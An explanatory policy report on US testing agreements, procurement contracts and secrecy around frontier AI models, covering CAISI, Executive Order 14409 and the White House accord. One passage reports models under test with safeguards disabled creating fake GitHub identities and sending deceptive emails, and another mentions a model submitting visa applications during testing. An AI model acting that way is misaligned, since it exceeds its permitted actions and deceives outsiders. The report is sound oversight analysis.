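# US government contracts with frontier AI developers: testing agreements, procurement and public scrutiny

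## What kinds of deals does the US government make with AI developers?

The US government makes two kinds of deals with the companies that build the most capable AI models: testing agreements and procurement contracts. Testing agreements give government scientists access to a company's models, often before public release and usually without payment. Procurement contracts let agencies use models for work ranging from drafting documents in a health department to military intelligence. The Department of Commerce runs the main testing centre. The Department of Defense and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases on behalf of other agencies, arrange much of the buying. The government signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, and the Department of Defense made its first large joint round of awards to these companies in July 2025.

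### Basic terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). The government uses the term more loosely. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to those four companies, it described frontier AI companies as leaders in developing the most advanced models. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published ten months later, the War Department (the administration's other name for the Department of Defense) applied the label to eight companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud and database company Oracle. A count of "frontier" companies under contract can therefore overstate how many makers of leading models the government deals with.

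A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model that gets 300 of 400 chemistry questions right against an answer key scores 75%, and anyone can compare that with another model's score on the same questions. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Every benchmark is an evaluation, but many evaluations have no answer key. Testers might, for instance, give a model a day to attack a mock company network and record how far it gets.

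Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block some requests. For example, a filter might stop an answer to a question about making nerve gas. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the model declines, so 30 refusals in 200 requests is a rate of 15%. The rate means little without knowing what the requests were, because a safety team wants a high rate on requests for weapons recipes, while a military customer may see a high rate on questions about targeting as a defect.

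Safeguards also complicate testing, because when a model refuses a question, evaluators can't tell whether it could have answered. So developers often give government evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The tested model may therefore differ from the one an agency later buys.

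The evaluators work at a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

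In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a separate, voluntary federal framework for testing the most advanced models, called "covered frontier models" in the order. The administration settled the details in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described the tests as measures of hacking ability.

### The legal forms

The legal form of a deal determines what happens on any point the parties did not write down, and it affects who can enforce the written terms. The table shows the usual position for each form, but individual deals can differ.

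| Form | Does money change hands? | Default rules | Disputes | Who normally sees the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding or research agreement | Usually not | Few; mostly what the parties write down | Discussion; either side can usually withdraw | The parties; the public gets an announcement |
| FAR contract | Agency pays vendor | Federal Acquisition Regulation, with its standard clauses | Contract Disputes Act; usually a claim for money | The parties; public notices; redacted copies under FOIA |
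| Other transaction agreement | Agency pays vendor, up to a ceiling | What the parties negotiate, within general federal law | Whatever procedure the agreement provides | The parties; reports to Congress; redacted copies under FOIA |
| Government-wide price agreement | Not at signing; each agency pays for its own orders | GSA's schedule terms, which rest on the FAR | Contract Disputes Act, order by order | The parties; GSA posts a summary |
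| Resale through an integrator | Agency pays integrator, which pays developer | The integrator's federal contract, plus a private licence | Agency with integrator; integrator with developer | The parties to each contract; the licence is private |

The 2024 testing agreements were memoranda of understanding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as a framework for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, joint research, and feedback to the companies. It did not mention payment. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the agreements non-binding. If so, a company that withheld a model would break its commitment, but the government could not sue it for breach of contract.

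Non-binding texts are also easy to rewrite. By May 2026 the two partnerships reflected "updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A federal laboratory can instead sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a binding contract to which it can contribute staff and equipment but not cash. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI uses only the word "agreements", without specifying their legal form.

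Ordinary purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. The FAR gives the government powers that a private customer would have to bargain for, such as the right to end a contract for its own convenience or to order changes midway. It also gives vendors some protection. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), a vendor in a dispute with the government typically has to keep performing, brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and usually receives compensation at the end. This process seldom prevents the conduct the vendor objected to. A company that loses the competition for a contract can instead protest to the Government Accountability Office or the US Court of Federal Claims.

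Ordinary procurement also creates a public record, sometimes before a contract is signed. On 19 October 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services posted a notice on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site, that it intended to buy continued use of Anthropic's Claude models without open competition. By the next day, Alder (2026) had published the department's justification and a procurement scholar's criticism of it in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. However, Alder found it difficult to tell from the notice alone which existing agreements the award would continue.

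Other transaction agreements (OTs) are binding contracts that fall outside most of the federal procurement system. The Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* explains that the government uses them to obtain leading-edge research and prototypes from commercial companies, some of which cannot or will not comply with procurement rules. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025) lists the FAR, the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply to OTs. The False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government, does apply.

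If a dispute arises, the parties therefore have only the procedure they negotiated. Tillipman relies on the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), which allows but does not require the parties to copy the ordinary dispute process into an OT. The parties can also change the agreement later through numbered amendments called modifications (P00003, for instance).

The Pentagon may use OTs for research, for prototypes and for follow-on production of a prototype that succeeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the normal limit for a prototype project at $500 million; above that, senior officials must find in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives, and must inform Congress. The four awards of July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, well under that line. (A ceiling is the most that the government may spend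 under an agreement, and actual payments can be far lower.)

OTs have become routine. The Pentagon's annual OT obligations rose from under $1 billion in fiscal year 2015 to over $15.5 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to a presentation from its Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation (OLDCC 2024). Part of the increase came from Covid-19 research, mainly on vaccines and treatments.

An OT is exempt from the usual rules on publication, but Congress receives regular reports on the Pentagon's use of OTs. According to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also still applies, though a promise of confidentiality in the agreement may narrow what an agency has to release.

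In a government-wide price agreement under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates a price with a developer, and each agency then decides whether to order. The September 2026 agreement with OpenAI requires no minimum order or spending commitment, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which relays GSA's release. Agencies can order through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing list of pre-negotiated contracts, either directly from OpenAI or through a reseller. GSA's online summary includes several terms missing from the press release, but a summary is not enough to show how the clauses work together.

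Finally, an agency can get a model as part of another company's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the integrator for the Maven Smart System, a military platform. Tillipman notes that Claude ran on classified networks through Maven. In this arrangement, the government has a contract with Palantir, which has a commercial agreement with Anthropic. Either agreement may restrict how the model is used, and the developer's own agreement with the Pentagon may not govern its use in the field. FOIA covers only federal records, so it may not cover a licence between two private companies.

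A developer can use several of these routes at once. When CDAO announced direct awards to four developers in 2025, it also said that the Pentagon already supplied AI models through Maven and through a workspace run by Ask Sage, another intermediary.

Outsiders often cannot tell which row of the table a deal belongs to. When OpenAI announced terms for use on classified networks in February 2026, it used the words "agreement", "contract" and "deal" but did not name the legal instrument. Tillipman argues that this matters because nobody can judge whether a published restriction is enforceable without knowing which instrument contains it. The eight-company announcement of May 2026 was similarly unclear, and DefenseScoop (2026) could describe the deals only as "formal agreements".

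### Where testing and buying overlap

The government learns about powerful AI models through procurement contracts as well as testing agreements. Officials present the testing agreements as a way to understand and check the models, and the procurement contracts as a way to use them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, obtained through a FOIA lawsuit, about the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These purchase agreements allow the Pentagon to share benchmark datasets for military uses with the companies. They also have the companies brief the Pentagon on model performance and forecast the risks of their own future models. Some of the government's knowledge about how these models perform, and how they might fail, therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

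Both kinds of deal also involve secrecy. Many of the pages The Intercept received were heavily redacted. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) criticised the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public too little about how it uses the tools. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework without publishing it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

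Testing agreements provide oversight only if the results reach someone who has the power and a reason to act on them. Procurement contracts give the government more leverage because it can refuse to buy, but the agency that could refuse also wants the product. Whether disclosing the terms would make companies and agencies more accountable depends on what the terms require and who could enforce them.

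### Main deals, August 2024 to December 2026

- 29 August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 14 July 2025: the Pentagon announces prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- August 2025: GSA announces its first OneGov prices for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
- 27 February 2026: the Pentagon and OpenAI reach a deal for use on classified networks.
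- 1 May 2026: the Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, is not among them.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 31 August 2026: the Pentagon announces the addition of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, beside Google's Gemini, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
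- 10 September 2026: GSA and OpenAI announce a new OneGov agreement, which runs through 2028, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.
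- 27 October 2026: GSA announces an expanded OneGov agreement with Anthropic, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- 3 December 2026: the White House announces that the accord's six signatories will hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline also reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

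## What do the testing agreements commit each side to?

Under the testing agreements, companies give government evaluators access to their models, and the evaluators tell the companies what they find. No publicly known term requires a company to fix a problem or lets the government delay a release. Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later added a classified test of hacking ability and a set of internal controls, but companies can decline these too. The government can still restrict a model under other laws, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

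| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Developers of covered frontier models, if they choose | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| What the company does | Gives access before and after release | Gives access for up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Sets up internal controls, a checking team, an outside audit and board oversight |
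| If a company declines | CAISI loses early access; no known penalty | The company can release without review | The company breaks a public promise; no legal penalty |
| If a model does badly | CAISI gives feedback; the company decides what to change | Officials share results "as appropriate"; the order gives them no power to block release | The company should fix the problem, and a board committee should check |
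| What the public can read | Press releases | The order, but not the framework that implements it | The two-page accord and a White House statement on deadlines |

### The CAISI agreements

NIST has announced the agreements in press releases but does not appear to have published their text. Even the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the 2024 agreements by quoting NIST's announcement. Outsiders therefore know the terms only from officials' summaries, which may leave out limits that the agreements contain.

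In its 2024 summary, NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access to major new models, and that the institute "plans to" give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. Neither phrase commits a company to hand over a particular model, or the institute to report back, by a particular date. FedScoop pointed out that the memoranda still went further than the general safety commitments 16 companies had already made, because they allowed government staff to review the models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

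By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes, but it described the purpose of the agreements differently. In 2024, it tied the tests to President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI and promised work across a range of risks. In 2026, it focused on national security and added that the agreements help the government understand international competition in AI. With this newer focus, evaluators might spend more time on hacking and weapons and less on, for instance, whether a model misleads its users. It is unclear from the press releases whether the clauses on access also changed.

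The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with announced agreements to five. US officials were growing alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The deals fulfilled a July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting models for national security risks. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and may have evaluated some models more than once.

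### How a test runs

For a pre-release test, a company gives CAISI access to a model before the public can use it. NIST has not stated how far ahead of release this happens or how long the evaluators keep access. Evaluators who get a model three days before launch may find a serious weakness too late for the company to retrain it, while an early version tested three months before launch may change so much that the results no longer apply.

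The evaluators then test what the model can do. NIST says companies "frequently" supply a version with weakened safeguards for this, which suggests a common practice but not necessarily a right that CAISI can insist on. Evaluators may also need the ordinary version. Microsoft included assessing safeguards among the aims of its testing work, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and evaluators can't assess safeguards that the company has switched off. For example, they could ask the version with weakened safeguards to write working attack code, to see whether it can, and then try to trick the ordinary version into doing the same.

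Testing models with weakened safeguards can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key cyber safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute then started work on new network controls and real-time monitoring. American evaluators could face the same problem, and NIST's announcements do not cover who is responsible if a model under test harms an outsider.

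The CAISI agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some test questions, such as those about nuclear weapon design, may be secret, and so may the correct answers. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This adds expertise that a small centre lacks. However, classified testing may limit what the company learns, because officials may be unable to share secret results in full with staff who lack security clearances.

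Evaluators report problems to the company, which decides what to fix. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". There is some evidence that companies act on these reports. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI and the UK institute identified security issues in the two companies' systems, and both companies described concrete improvements made as a result. But NIST and the companies all had reason to publicise a success, and outsiders might never hear of a case in which a company rejected the advice.

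CAISI can test a model again after release. This is useful because pre-launch results can soon go out of date as users find new ways round safeguards and companies connect their models to new tools. NIST has not said whether companies must tell CAISI about such changes. Its announcements also do not cover whether test results go to the agencies that buy models, although CAISI has a separate memorandum with GSA.

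A company could also stop cooperating. If the agreements are non-binding, as Jackson reported the 2024 memoranda were, CAISI could do little except test the public version, as any customer could.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computer systems, but Section 3 covers frontier models and gives security agencies the leading role. Lutnick had made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI systems, but under the order the Commerce Department is only consulted on the design of the new process.

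Section 3(a) directs the agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold.

The order does not give a number for the threshold. If the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and the agencies set the threshold at 60, a model that completed 65 would be covered. A high score therefore indicates risk, but only from hacking. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology but little hacking skill would not be covered.

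The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director would both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. It acknowledges that this would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Pentagon. Those contracts would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but less clearly independent of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

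Section 3(b) sets out what a developer can do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

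Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it, although press reports usually describe the period as a review before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's 30 days would start on 30 January. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

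An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. According to PPC Land, Trump put off signing that version after industry objections, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

The government takes on obligations too. Its access to a company's product before launch is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. But section 5 rules out using the order as grounds to sue the government, so a company that wanted an enforceable promise of secrecy would need to get it in a separate contract or rely on other law.

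Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a requirement to get a licence, permit or clearance before developing or releasing a model. The order therefore does not stop a developer from ignoring the framework, or from taking part and releasing a model despite a worrying result.

### What companies heard about the framework

The White House presented the framework to companies on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it. Accounts of its contents come from people briefed on it, and some details may be wrong or out of date. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is looser than the order's, which depends on a cyber threshold alone. The classified benchmark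 might make the definition more precise, but a company could not confirm this from the published text.

The order also does not contain the reported exclusion of open models, and does not mention such models at all. Open models, also called open-weight models, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. According to Axios, the framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, so the exclusion may not last.

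There is a strong safety case for including open models, because a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, and a test before release may be the last chance to act on a problem. But a voluntary American process would probably do little about the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer argued that such a process was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Nolan reported that some American open-model developers are concerned that, if they are left out, customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

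The reported procedure goes into more detail than NIST has given for the CAISI agreements:

- Companies should submit models that are close to launch, which makes it more likely that the results will apply to the released product.
- The models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.
- Officials from several agencies would carry out the review.
- "Employees" would have limited access to the models during the review.

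The last of these could mean government employees or company employees. Nolan reads it as apparently covering company staff. If so, it would be a real constraint, because developers often use unreleased models internally. One such model played a part in the hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer. The constraint would also give companies a reason to submit models late or not at all.

According to a second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, companies sent edits on a draft of the terms but could not scan or photograph the final version. A company might therefore have only its staff's notes and memories to check what it had agreed to. Axios also reported that the final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

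### What declining could cost

The order has no penalty for developers that stay out. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as one way the framework could leave gaps. Some companies may stay out because they know too little about the terms, a concern industry figures raised with Semafor.

Companies may still feel pressure to join. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". He argues that a voluntary review can work like a compulsory one if companies fear what officials might do to those that refuse.

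The government gave companies some grounds for that fear in June 2026. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Executive Order 14409 leaves such powers intact, because its rejection of licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws.

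In July, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. This is weak evidence that the companies cooperated out of fear, because both already had testing agreements with CAISI and Forlini does not report that Anthropic had refused a test. The June episode shows that officials can stop the distribution of a model they consider dangerous, whether or not its developer has a testing agreement.

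### Access for British testers

The UK has been involved in American testing from the start. In 2024, the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on its feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two institutes had their own memorandum on developing a common approach, according to FedScoop. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK alongside its CAISI deal in May 2026.

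In September 2026, US officials asked developers to give American testers access to new models before the UK institute gets it. NIST's announcements of the CAISI agreements do not mention this order, so the request seems to go beyond the publicly known terms. If companies comply without starting the process earlier, the British testers will have less time before launch, and joint tests like those of 2025 will be harder to arrange. The executive order does not settle the matter, because it does not define "trusted partners". Axios reported in August that it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

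### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, concerns what companies do inside their own organisations. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Trump published the two-page text on his social network, Truth Social. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

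1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
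4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Government scientists test models under the CAISI agreements, whereas under the accord each company hires its own auditor. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to send them to the government. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies in NIST's announcements, while Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the accord's six signatories.

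The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting with the companies. Stan lists five commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety.
- By 31 December 2026, hire an external auditor.
- By 31 December 2026, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
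- By 31 January 2027, try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping to the accord.

The deadlines are easier to check than the original pledge, but some would be easy to meet without much change. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could comply by signing a contract on 31 December with an audit firm that has not yet examined anything. The board meeting is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes the minimum standards as "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and a shared standard would make the audits easier to compare.

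The accord creates no new rules, though a company that misses a deadline would break a public promise to the president. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. If an auditor finds a model unsafe, the company should fix the problem, but Mascellino's account includes no requirement to pause training or delay a release.

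The administration has since taken a sterner tone on incidents. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the warning came as the task force took up its first case, in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so the penalty for failing to report an incident remains unclear. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government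 should handle the technology.

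## How much of the testing can outsiders see?

Outsiders can read several CAISI reports on Chinese models and some guidance on testing methods, but very little about CAISI's tests of American models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's public record of its work includes only a handful of reports on particular models. The two on American models date from 2024. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. It has since published three reports on Chinese models and none on American models.

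### What CAISI has published

The table lists the main public reports up to early December 2026.

| Published | Model | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US | Pre-release test, with the UK |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Pre-release test, with the UK |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
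| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Capabilities and cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Capabilities and safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Hacking ability, with the UK |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Hacking ability |

Four of these reports came out before June 2026, by which time CAISI had completed 40 evaluations. The published share is only roughly a tenth, because one report can cover several models and CAISI does not appear to have published a list of the 40. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes the 40 as a public track record, but NIST's list does not support this.

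In both 2024 cases, the government tested an American model before release and published its findings afterwards, so there is a precedent for reporting on pre-release tests.

CAISI may find it easier to publish on Chinese models. It has no announced agreements with Chinese developers, so it can test their models as any customer could and owes them no confidentiality. American companies give it early access under agreements that outsiders can't read. It is unclear whether those agreements let a company block or edit a report.

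CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some information about American models, which it uses for comparison. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. But those American models had been on sale for months, and their scores do not show what CAISI found when it tested new models before release.

Politics may also affect which reports appear. When NIST published its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was more even-handed. CAISI criticised some of the model's safeguards, but also called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later, with a full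 21-page report.

The centre has also kept publishing guidance. In autumn 2026, it issued key practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. In November, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives its user. To measure it, evaluators might give one group of novices a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare how many steps of a laboratory procedure each group completes. Outside experts can use such guidance to criticise the government's methods, but they can't learn from it what CAISI found in a particular model.

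### The June 2026 pause

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. The Journal cited unnamed sources and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

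The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also described the instruction but relied on another outlet's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

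CAISI resumed publishing on Chinese models about five weeks after the Journal's report, with the GLM-5.2 assessment. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed within a week. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a third assessment, from September. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping.

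The pattern may mean that officials have lifted the pause, or that it only ever applied to American models. Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which. The lack of reports on American models began long before June 2026. NIST's list shows none in the 18 months before the pause, although the centre was testing these models then. Even without the pause, CAISI might publish nothing about American models.

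### The withheld framework

On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Later that week, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would get the details.

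The executive order treats the parts of the process differently:

- The benchmarking process for hacking ability is classified.
- The threshold that makes a model "covered" is also classified, though officials may share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- The order does not classify the framework itself, but does not require the White House to publish it either.

The White House therefore chose to withhold a document it could have released. An official told Axios that the unclassified status of such documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

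Officials may have good reason to hide some of the framework, such as how the government protects a model's files from theft. They have less obvious reason to hide the criteria for choosing trusted partners, or what happens when officials and a company disagree about a result, because publishing those would not reveal the hacking test.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House was acting for national security reasons or wanted to avoid input from outside experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit quoted by Nolan, argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put a civilian agency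 in charge of oversight, partly so that people outside the security agencies could question it.

Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, while companies that the White House did not invite to the August meeting did not know what it said. A small developer might have to plan a release without knowing whether its model was likely to be covered.

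The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for records of the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in late October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An agency can withhold records under FOIA only if one of the law's exemptions applies, and a court can review its decision.

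### CAISI and the White House

The White House has become more involved in running CAISI during 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, dates the change to about April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage the centre. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

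On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This may be the change that The Information described, or an interim step towards it. According to the AP story, carried by ABC News, the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but issued a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

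Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the AI industry. The Associated Press reports no case of this. But if a political appointee softened a report on an American model, outsiders would have no earlier public version to compare it with, and might not know the report existed.

The centre has never had the legal protections of an independent agency. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The new arrangement gives more control to officials who have opposed disclosure. Cairncross reportedly helped to order the June pause, now helps to manage the centre, and leads the office that refused to release the framework documents.

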